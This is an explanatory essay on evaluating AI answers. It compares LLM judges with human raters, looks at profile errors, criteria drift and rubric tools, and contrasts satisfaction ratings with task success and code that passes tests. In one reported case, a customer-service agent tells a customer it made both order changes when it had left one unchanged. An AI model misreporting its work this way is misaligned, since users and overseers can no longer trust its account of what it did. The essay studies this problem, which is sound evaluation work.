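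The researchers compared the average ratings of personalized answers that explicitly mentioned an attribute with those that didn't. Human raters scored answers with a mention 0.03 points higher, which is almost no difference. Several of the open-weight judges, which are models anyone can download, also scored those answers higher. GPT-5.4 was close to the human raters, scoring answers with a mention 0.07 points lower than answers without one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 0.39 points lower, a penalty the human raters didn't apply.

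These gaps come from comparing different answers, which may have differed in other ways. A cleaner test would compare the same answer with and without the mention. A human average near zero can also hide disagreement, since one person may enjoy a personal opening that another finds intrusive.

Models that mentioned attributes more often in their own answers also tended to reward such mentions more when judging. The rank correlation was 0.90, but across only five models. If the pattern holds, a developer who uses the same model to write and judge answers will miss this habit.

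The judges also overrated personalization in general. People gave the personalized answers an average of 3.18, barely above the neutral 3, and rated 54.6% of them no better than the generic version.

| Judge | Average rating | Rank correlation with human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 3.18 | – |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.41 | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.43 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 3.49 | 0.18 |
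| GPT-5.4 | 3.52 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.02 | 0.38 |

Llama inflated its ratings the most but ranked the answers most like people did. Gemma's average rating was closest to the human average, even though its ranking matched people's the least, so a developer who checked only averages would choose the wrong judge. The human ratings are also an imperfect standard, because the raters were judging on behalf of somebody else and agreed only modestly with each other (a weighted kappa of 0.31). Zhang and colleagues note that the person receiving the answer should ideally judge it.

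### When the profile is wrong

The earlier DNA calculation shows how accurate a profile has to be. Without one, always picking the general text is right for the 70% of users who are general readers. Now suppose a profile labels each user as a general reader or an engineer, and the label is correct for a share *a* of each group. A judge that trusts the label is right for a share *a* of all users. The profile therefore helps only if it is more than 70% accurate. If a matching text is worth 5 points and the other text 2, a profile that is 60% accurate gives an average of

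0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.8,

which is worse than the 4.1 that users would get with no profile.

A careful judge would discount the label. With a 60% accurate profile, the probability that a user labelled "engineer" really is one is

(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.39,

so the general text is still the better choice. But a judge usually receives a profile as a list of facts, without any estimate of how reliable they are.

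Profiles that models write from conversations contain many errors. Zhang and colleagues found that an extraction model inferred from one translation request that a user "is learning French", and from a fictional cover letter that another user had five years of marketing experience. In *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), models given three facts about a user wrote personalized content, and nearly half of their claims about the user had no basis in what the user had shared.

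A true fact can also mislead if it is irrelevant to the request. The human raters marked about 20% of attributes as relevant to a given prompt, while models marked 40–60%. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) describes a user who likes a lively home full of guests and asks for help with a moody cat. The stored preference made words such as "reunion" far more likely to appear in the answer. That test was of the model writing the answer, but a judge that overestimates relevance might well approve of such an answer. A judge with suitable guidelines can catch these errors, since GPT-4.1 agreed closely with two human raters who followed the same guidelines (a weighted kappa of 0.87).

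Gaps in a profile can do as much harm as false entries. *PersEvalBench* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) had judges decide whether a reply used a user's history properly, ignored something that still applied, or used something that didn't. For example, if a user insists on online-only options and later switches to a hybrid one, a reply that follows the old rule uses outdated information. When the researchers deleted the relevant parts of the history, the rate at which judges wrongly faulted correct replies rose by 55.2 percentage points. Deleting the same number of unrelated turns changed the rate by only 2 points. If a profile omits the user's latest decision, the judge will often mark down the reply that respects it.

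Even with the full history, judges struggled to decide how to apply it. People recognized 94% of the replies that ignored an applicable preference, compared with 64% for the best judge Liu and colleagues report. Judges often flagged a faulty reply but named the opposite fault. One judge did better than people on replies that used information they should have left out, recognizing 70% compared with 56%, but it also raised many more false alarms on correct replies.

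One possible safeguard is to ask the judge how certain it is. In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (2024), judges used a short description of a real person to predict which of two answers that person would prefer. They were unreliable overall, partly because the descriptions often lacked the relevant facts, but they were right more than 80% of the time when they reported high certainty. In those cases, they did better than other people who made the same predictions.

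A judge's stated certainty can help detect a profile with too little information, but it is much less likely to help detect a false one. A judge wrongly told that the reader is an engineer still has every reason to be sure about the programming analogy. Judges are also poor at rating their own reliability. In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) found that judges' confidence considerably overstates how often they are right. In *The Personalization Mirage*, the models that reported the least unsupported guessing tended to do more of it.

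Checking the profile itself works better. Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier on human labels to flag unsupported attributes, then had the extraction model revise them. On 250 attributes, this raised the share that people accepted from 58% to over 90%. A developer can also run the judge with and without the profile. If the judge picks a different winner, someone, ideally the user, should check the profile entry responsible.

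### Inferring requirements from behavior

People's behavior may also reveal what they need. *MapSatisfyBench* (Bai, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses anonymized records from Amap, Alibaba's map service, to find requirements that users never typed. In one example, a user searches for a hospital near a railway station and then asks, "How can I get there?" Driving directions and public transport directions both answer the question, but someone who has just arrived by train without a car can use only the public transport directions.

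The method has three steps:

1. **Restore the full need.** Models and human experts study what the user did before and after the question, along with the time and place.
2. **Identify what the question left out.** They compare the full need with the user's words and list the unstated requirements.
3. **Filter the list.** They keep a requirement only if the assistant could have inferred it from information available before it replied.

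The third step makes the test fair to the assistant by filtering out needs that nothing beforehand pointed to. If a user later drives to a pharmacy with no earlier sign of the trip, the benchmark doesn't penalize a reply for leaving the pharmacy out. But the needs it filters out are still real, so a reply can get full marks and still fail the user. A clarifying question might have uncovered those needs.

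Each remaining requirement is weighted by how strongly the evidence supports it, and a judge scores the reply from 0 to 1 on how well it meets that requirement. The total is the weighted average of these scores.

The weight multiplies the strength of the user's past habits by the strength of the evidence in the current session. Suppose, for the hospital trip, that the session strongly indicates that the user has no car, which gives a weight of 1.2. The user also chose routes with little walking on 6 of 10 past trips, which gives 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 after the method's discount for routine habits. A driving route with no walking scores

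(1.2 × 0 + 0.48 × 1) / 1.68 = 0.29,

and a bus route with a fairly long walk, which earns 0.25 for the second requirement, scores 0.79. The order is right, but a route that the user can't take still earns 0.29. Bai and colleagues label having no car a hard constraint, yet it only lowers the average and doesn't veto the reply. This is the same weakness as in rubrics that add up points.

On the 500 cases, assistants met most stated requirements but fewer unstated ones. The best scores were 0.93 for stated requirements (GPT-5.3) and 0.72 for unstated ones (Claude Opus 4.6). The assistants could look up a user's profile but seldom did.

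People scored 68 of the assistants' conversations to check the judge, which was also GPT-5.3. For unstated requirements, the judge's score was within 0.05 of the human score in 90.6% of cases, with an average error of 0.013. For stated requirements, the figures were 98.4% and 0.005. These percentages are consistent with totals of 64 and 63 cases rather than 68, so a few conversations probably had no usable score.

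That is much closer agreement than Peng found for goal alignment, but the task was easier. The judge and the people both had the finished list of requirements and only had to decide whether the reply met them, so their agreement doesn't test whether the list was right. Behavior can mislead, because someone who took the bus may have wanted a taxi and found none. Nobody asked the users, so the scores measure how well a reply fits an expert reading of their records.

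### Criteria that change as people read

Users often don't know their criteria until they see some outputs, so asking them to write the criteria may not avoid all this guessing. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues watched nine professionals, who all build software with language models, use a tool called EvalGen. The task was to extract well-known people and other entities from 100 tweets and describe each in a sentence.

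In EvalGen, a model suggests criteria based on the prompt, and the user edits them. The tool then writes several checks for each criterion, some as code and some as prompts for a judge. Meanwhile, the user marks sample outputs as good or bad, and the tool keeps the checks that best match those marks.

As participants read more outputs, they added criteria, redefined others and went back to change earlier marks. A participant who had started with the criteria said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first. But the two who started by marking outputs also kept refining their criteria, and one of them discovered rules that the prompt didn't contain. Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out those criteria partly by grading.

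The study was small, and most participants worked on a task the researchers had chosen. They had no use for a list of entities from tweets, so some of the drift may reflect them working out what the task was. Someone who needed the output might start with firmer criteria. When asked whether the finished checks matched their own marks, participants gave ratings from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale, with an average of 3.8.

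Other studies also suggest that it is hard to set criteria before seeing outputs. Pan, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Centered Design Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*, interviewed eight practitioners as they set up a judge for news headlines. One struggled because he had to define his criteria before seeing any headlines, and another found it hard to decide "what it means for a title to be good". The dietitians, teachers and lay users in Szymanski and colleagues' study also changed their criteria after reading outputs, and the groups' criteria became more alike. The groups may have discovered the same real requirements, or the outputs may have drawn everyone's attention to the same features.

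### Helping users write a rubric

*iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that supports this back-and-forth. The user writes a rubric with weighted criteria and a description of each score level, and GPT-4.1 applies it to a piece of writing. The user can ask why the text received a score, why it didn't receive a higher one, and how to change it to reach a chosen level. The tool also gives this kind of feedback on the rubric itself, using a "rubric of rubrics" to check whether the criteria suit the task, the levels are distinct and the wording is descriptive.

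Two experiments compared iRULER with simpler kinds of feedback. In one, 48 people revised essays using a published rubric. In the other, 36 people wrote rubrics for advertising copy and student speeches. A judge scored the results out of 100.

| Feedback | Gain in essay score | Score of the finished rubric |
|---|---|---|
| General comments and a chat with the model | 16.2 | 78.4 |
| Scores for each criterion and a chat | 23.8 | 79.7 |
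| iRULER | 30.8 | 86.3 |

iRULER's lead over the middle option was statistically significant for the rubrics but not for the essays. Its users also rated the feedback on their rubrics as more correct than that group did, but neither experiment found a significant difference in how much control people felt they had.

The rubric scores need some caution because the same standard, the rubric of rubrics, was used both to improve the rubrics and to score them. Users could ask iRULER to rewrite their whole rubric to reach a higher level on that standard, then adopt the new version with one click. A second judge that gave only an overall score also rated the iRULER rubrics higher, so the tool probably did more than fit the rubrics to the standard. But a rubric can have distinct levels and clear wording and still leave out what its author needs.

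The evidence for the essay scores is stronger. Two experienced writing tutors scored 96 of the essays, and their totals agreed closely with the judge's (weighted kappa of 0.88). But this comparison used the published rubric, so it is weak evidence of how well the judge applies a rubric that a user has just invented.

The test closest to this problem had only six participants and no comparison group. Participants wrote their own rubrics, applied them to a text and revised both, returning to the rubric about twice on average. One participant noticed that the tool was correcting grammar under "organization" and narrowed that criterion to structure. Another found that using a rubric immediately exposed its flaws, but that thinking about the quality of the rubric and the text at the same time was overwhelming. Scores rose by an average of 7.5 points for the rubrics and 10.5 for the texts. This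 shows that people can find and fix faults in a rubric by using it, but not that their texts become more useful than they would have been otherwise.

### Writing criteria before or after seeing the outputs

If reading outputs helps people discover what they want, a list of criteria written in advance will be incomplete. But someone who writes criteria afterwards can fit them to a favorite, even without meaning to. Suppose two prompts produce equally useful answers, and a developer who wrote one of them tries five reasonable rubrics. If each rubric is equally likely to favor either prompt, independently of the others, the chance that at least one favors the developer's own prompt is

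1 − 0.5⁵ = 97%.

The developer can then sincerely defend that rubric as the one that captures what matters.

The tool that Pan and colleagues studied hides the models' names while users choose the best output. This keeps loyalty to a model from influencing their choice, but a user who likes one answer's style can still write a criterion that rewards that style.

Reading the outputs first can also lower people's expectations. If every sample answer about the painkiller explains dosing by weight but none gives a volume, a parent may compare the explanations and forget to ask for the number of milliliters. A requirement that no output meets is easier to think of before reading them.

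A user can combine the two approaches by revising the criteria on one set of outputs and testing them on another. The user writes a purpose statement before reading any outputs, then reads a sample, revises the criteria and notes the reason for each change. The criteria then stay fixed while the judge applies them to outputs the user hasn't seen. Criteria that capture a real requirement should still separate good answers from bad ones in the new set, unlike criteria that only described one attractive answer.

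This works when the purpose stays the same and only the criteria change, which is probably the usual case. An engineer who reads a few explanations of DNA may find loose analogies irritating, but still wants to understand DNA. Criteria drift alone therefore doesn't show that people lack a stable purpose.

A user's purpose sometimes changes as they read the outputs. Someone who asks for a five-day trip through Switzerland might read the plans, see the cost and decide on a weekend closer to home. A judge that uses the original statement of purpose will then reward the best plan for a trip the user no longer wants. The most useful answer may have been the one that made the cost clear, but neither the original criteria nor the new ones would necessarily credit it for that.

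## User ratings compared with finished tasks

Most of the tests so far have checked a judge against people's opinions of an answer. For some requests, a developer can instead check whether the user got what they needed, such as a changed booking or working code. The developer can also use these results to test whether people's ratings show which requests succeeded. If they don't, a judge that reproduces those ratings won't either.

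### Satisfied customers whose requests failed

*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) ran such a test on customer service. In its main benchmark, τ²-bench, an AI agent works for an online shop or an airline, and another language model plays a customer with a request. A program then checks the result, mainly by comparing the company's database with the one the correct actions would have produced.

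Three people rated satisfaction in the same 150 conversations from 1 to 7. They saw the messages between the customer and the agent, but not the agent's actions in the database. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.85 with one another. Ratings from two judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, had correlations of 0.85 and 0.83 with the human ratings, so by the usual test the judges agreed with people about as well as another person would.

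The raters' satisfaction did not predict whether customers got what they asked for. The request failed in 23 of the 40 conversations rated 5 or higher (57.5%) and in 63 of the other 110 (57.3%).

Bodhwani and colleagues also report the AUC (area under the curve), which doesn't depend on the rating at which a user counts as "satisfied". It is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Suppose two successful conversations have ratings of 6 and 3, and two failed ones have 5 and 2. The success has the higher rating in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. A perfect score is 1 and guessing gives 0.5. Human satisfaction ratings had an AUC of 0.44, slightly worse than guessing, though the difference could be due to chance.

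In one conversation, a customer asked the agent to change all pending T-shirt orders to a small purple polyester V-neck. The agent reported that it had made both changes, and the customer left satisfied. The raters gave the conversation an average of 5.5, but the agent had left one order unchanged.

The sample also included four deliberately impaired agents. One was limited to six steps, so its conversations ended before it could finish the job. It completed none of its tasks, yet its average rating was 4.64, higher than seven of the eight agents without severe limits, which completed 62–68% of theirs. Each of these averages is based on only about a dozen rated conversations. A length limit cut off the messages of the other three impaired agents, which received the three lowest ratings. Users gave low ratings when they could see that messages were cut off, but a conversation that stopped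 early still seemed helpful up to that point.

### Why satisfaction and success came apart

The raters' instructions explain part of the result. Bodhwani and colleagues asked them to rate "the feeling of being served, not the mechanics", and the raters saw nothing that could reveal that the order was unchanged. A real customer would find out when the wrong shirt arrived. The study therefore shows that an onlooker's satisfaction at the end of a chat is a poor guide to success, but it doesn't show the same for customers' own satisfaction.

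Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) report a larger experiment in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, in which 451 people held the conversations themselves, playing the customer in 165 tasks from an earlier version of the benchmark. The automatic success score was again largely unrelated to the quality people perceived, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the score. They argue that checking for one exact database state can reject another valid way of resolving a request and leaves out much of what people care about.

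Both explanations can be true. An agent that correctly refuses a refund passes the check, but the customer may still be annoyed, so satisfaction and success can differ without either measure being wrong. In the T-shirt case, the customer stated the outcome they wanted and didn't get it. The automatic check is the better standard there, because the request can't reasonably be read as allowing one order to stay unchanged.

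Asking users to rate a result again after they have checked it doesn't always produce a more accurate rating. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) had simulated users rate agents that work on websites. In some cases, the user had asked only for a draft or had asked to review the action first, and the agent correctly stopped before changing the site. At that point, 62% of these users considered the task done. After they looked at the site and found no change, their average satisfaction was 1.86 out of 5.

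### A judge with the goal and the rules

Bodhwani and colleagues also compared two kinds of judge on about 3,700 conversations from 25 agents. One imitated the human raters, reading only the messages and scoring how the chat felt. The other read the customer's goal and the agent's actions, and was instructed to put following company rules first and resolving the request second. The request failed in 40.2% of the conversations.

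| Judge | Failures among conversations it approved | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction only | 32.7% | 0.49 |
| Goal, rules and actions | 20.0% | 0.73 |

The second judge was clearly better at detecting success, but it had both extra information and different instructions, and the experiment can't separate their effects. Its advantage was smaller on the 150 conversations that people had rated. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, 48% of the conversations it approved (30 of 63) had failed, compared with 57% of the whole sample. It gave the T-shirt conversation 7 out of 7, even though its input included the agent's incomplete actions.

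The judge did better on a tutoring conversation about a counting problem. Eleven players each pass to every other player three times, so there are 11 × 10 × 3 = 330 passes. The tutor told the student the answer was 165. A person rated the conversation 10 out of 10, while the judge gave it 1 out of 7.

Averaging over many conversations makes judges look much more reliable. The second judge's ranking of the 25 agents correlated at 0.94 with their success rates. But when two agents' success rates differed by less than 10 percentage points, it ranked the worse agent higher 31% of the time. The satisfaction-only judge did so 30% of the time, so giving the judge the goal and the rules was no advantage in the close comparisons that developers often have to make.

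This may also explain why some studies find that satisfaction correlates strongly with success. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.87 between users' satisfaction and the share of steps that voice assistants completed. Those assistants ranged widely in ability, and one completed only 30% of the steps. Satisfaction ratings can help researchers tell a competent assistant from a poor one even if they don't show whether a particular request succeeded.

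### Covering a need the raters couldn't see

A database can show whether an order changed, but many unstated requirements leave no record. In *AURA*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had to write down the hidden need so they could measure whether an answer met it. In their simulated town, someone might ask, "Where is Lin Wei?" The literal answer is a café, but the person may want to know whether Lin Wei is free to chat. Her location is public, but finding out her mood and availability requires a lookup.

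Before answering, AURA estimates how far the likely need is from the literal question, on a scale from 0 to 1. It allows more lookups when the gap is larger. For the question about Lin Wei, it estimated a gap of 0.6, which allowed three lookups, but it stopped after two because it had found that she was busy.

Li and colleagues wrote 100 questions, each with a hidden need, and had a judge score how well each answer covered that need, from 0 to 1. AURA averaged 0.804. An ordinary agent with the same lookup tools averaged 0.733, and a model that answered only the literal question averaged 0.223.

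Eight people then compared AURA's answers with the ordinary agent's on 50 of the questions, using a five-point scale.

| Quality | AURA | Ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 3.49 | 3.37 |
| Awareness of the surroundings | 3.72 | 3.50 |
| Believability | 3.65 | 3.63 |
| Factual accuracy | 3.65 | 3.93 |

The only statistically significant difference was in factual accuracy, where AURA scored lower. None of the eight raters gave it the higher average for accuracy.

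The helpfulness ratings are weak evidence against the need score. Li and colleagues withheld the hidden need from the raters because it was the answer key, so the raters couldn't know that someone asking for Lin Wei's location wanted to talk to her. A remark about her availability could easily look like padding to them. Like the MT-Bench raters, they judged answers without knowing what anyone wanted them for. They also agreed only weakly with each other (an average correlation of 0.24), and a gain of 0.07 in coverage may be too small for people to notice.

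The raters are more credible than the need score on accuracy because they could see the true state of the town, including the hidden facts, while the need score did not penalize unsupported additions. AURA's answers were nearly twice as long as the ordinary agent's. Li and colleagues accept the explanation that AURA produces more content and that a larger share of it is unsupported.

An earlier comparison shows how much it matters that raters can check the facts. When raters couldn't see the hidden state of the town, they scored AURA 1.4 to 1.9 points above a plain language model on every quality, including accuracy. One rater preferred the plain model, and said they had counted plausible details as errors when they couldn't verify them. The plain model was also a weaker opponent than the ordinary agent, so the raters' lack of information explains only part of the difference.

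The need score has its own problems. The researchers wrote the needs themselves, and some people who ask where Lin Wei is only want her location. GPT-4o-mini also judged answers it had written itself. AURA probably covers the written needs more often, since the gain reappeared when other models wrote the answers, but neither measure shows that a user would be better off. A more direct test would give people the goal of catching Lin Wei at a good moment, let them act on one of the answers, and record whether they succeeded.

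### Code that passes its tests

Many software benchmarks count a task as finished if the code passes automatic tests, which run the code and check its results. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared these tests with what a software project needs before it can accept a change.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. It passed the tests written by the projects' developers 38% of the time. METR's researchers reviewed 15 of its submissions by hand, four of which had passed the tests, and judged none ready to use. The table shows the share of submissions with each problem.

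| Problem | Failed the tests (11) | Passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or similar errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Passing the tests was weak evidence that a submission met the other requirements. The researchers estimated that the four passing submissions would take an average of 26 minutes each to fix, while the original tasks had taken people an average of 1.3 hours. The agent had therefore done useful work, which a verdict of "not ready" does not reflect.

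The sample was only four submissions, and the reviewers were not the developers who run the projects. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) addressed both weaknesses. Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models for three projects, along with 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. They approved only 68% of the human-written changes.

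METR used that 68% as the benchmark for the AI models, so a model with 34% of its changes approved would get an adjusted score of 34/68 = 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the automatic tests. They rejected some changes for poor style or not following the project's standards, some for breaking other code, and some for not fixing the original problem.

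The study's newest models were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the size of the gap is out of date. Joel Becker, one of the researchers, notes in The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* that rapid progress can quickly close even large gaps. The models also had one attempt each, while a human developer can usually revise a change after review.

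A maintainer's decision whether to accept code is a better measure of whether it serves its purpose than an automatic test, because the maintainer knows how the project will use it. But the maintainer judges the code for that particular use. Someone who needs a script to rename some files once has little use for documentation or a consistent style, so the automatic test may be the better standard for them.

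Reviewers can also accept code that doesn't achieve its purpose. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes by AI agents meant to make software faster. Of 30 that projects had accepted, 18 delivered the improvement by the researchers' criterion, while 9 gave no significant gain or made the software slower. The tests supplied with the change also passed on the old, slow code in 17 of the 28 accepted changes where this could be checked, so those tests couldn't have shown that the change made the software faster.

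### Whether simulated users can stand in for real ones

Tests with real people are expensive, so developers often use a language model to play the user, as Bodhwani and colleagues did. A simulated user can hold thousands of conversations, and the developer knows its goal exactly. The results are useful only if agents succeed or fail with the simulated user for the same reasons they do with people.

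*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* tested this by training copies of a small assistant with different simulated users, then having 283 people compare the results on writing tasks. One simulator was a language model instructed to act like a user. Another was the same model after further training on messages that real people had sent to chatbots.

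Training with the first simulator raised the assistant's score from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 in conversations with that simulator. But people preferred the trained assistant to the original only 51% of the time, no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the more realistic simulator 58% of the time. A developer who tested only with the first simulator would have seen a large improvement that real users didn't notice. But even this study measured only preference, because participants picked the better reply at each turn.

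Zhou and colleagues found that, compared with real users, simulated customers cooperated too readily, gave all their information early and rarely pushed back when the agent made a mistake. This raised the agents' success rates. The simulators also rated the conversations too generously. GPT-5.1's overall scores were higher than people's by 18% of the scale.

A simulator can estimate an agent's average success rate fairly well and still be wrong about particular tasks. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 shopping tasks spread evenly across six levels of difficulty, from those an agent never completed for a simulated customer to those it always completed. The average success rate was therefore 50% in simulation, compared with 45% with people in the United States. But on tasks with a 60% success rate in simulation, the agent succeeded with only 39% of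 people, and on those it had never completed in simulation, it succeeded with 31%.

Part of that last difference probably comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. They ran each task five times with the simulator, and an agent that fails a task five times may still succeed on the sixth. The choice of tasks can't explain the differences between groups of people. The agent succeeded 51% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English, a gap that wouldn't show up in tests with a single simulated customer.

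The exact rates in *GAUGE* also depend on the simulator. When Bodhwani and colleagues replaced the model playing the customer in part of their experiment, the agent's success rate fell from 32% to 21%. The main finding held, since most of the conversations that the satisfaction-only judge approved were failures with either simulator. Simulated users are therefore more useful for finding faults than for estimating how often real users will succeed.

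### When the outcome is a poor standard

Outcomes have practical limits too. They can take a long time to arrive, and chance may hide a real difference. Suppose one version of an assistant writes job applications that lead to an interview 10% of the time, and a better version raises this to 12%. A common rule of thumb for the number of applications needed in each group is

n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²,

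where p is the average success rate and d is the difference to detect. Here that gives 16 × 0.11 × 0.89 / 0.02² ≈ 3,900 applications per version. By the time the employers had replied, the developer would probably have replaced both versions. A judge can score the same letters in minutes, and the count of follow-up prompts is available as soon as the user stops.

The result also depends on things other than the answer. A child may recover although the parent gave the wrong dose of painkiller, and a good job application may fail because the company has stopped hiring. Randomly assigning users to different versions evens out these causes over many cases, but it can't show whether a single answer was good.

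Decisions about whether to accept code have the same problem. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) studied 8,106 fixes by AI agents and found that some were not merged because of timing or the team's workflow. In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), reviewers were less willing to accept unexplained changes from AI than from humans, even when both had passed the automatic checks. For changes that reorganize code without altering what it does, 146 respondents rated the AI version lower and 21 rated it higher. Acceptance therefore measures attitudes to AI as well as code quality, unless reviewers don't know who wrote the code, as in METR's second study.

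It may be unclear what counts as the outcome of advice. If someone is advised to take a job and is unhappy in it a year later, the advice may still have been sensible given what they knew at the time. Nobody can observe how the other choice would have turned out. A developer can check whether the answer covered the facts that mattered to the decision, but this brings back the problem of knowing which facts those were.

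Finishing the immediate task may not measure learning. If a tutor gives a pupil the correct answer, the exercise is finished and the pupil may be satisfied, but may be unable to solve the next problem alone. A better test is whether the pupil can solve a similar problem without help a week later. *GAUGE* used the correctness of the answer in its tutoring conversations, which catches the tutor who said 165 but wouldn't catch one who simply gave the pupil the correct answer, 330.

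Where outcomes are available, a developer can collect a small sample of them to check the cheaper judge. Bodhwani and colleagues recommend doing this periodically and whenever the judge, the simulator or the set of agents changes. The sample should include some close comparisons, where judges are least reliable.

Finished tasks are usually more trustworthy evidence than user ratings, but creative work can reverse this. If someone wants a poem for their own pleasure, whether they like it is the outcome. If the poem is for a friend's wedding, their rating is only a prediction of how the guests will receive it.
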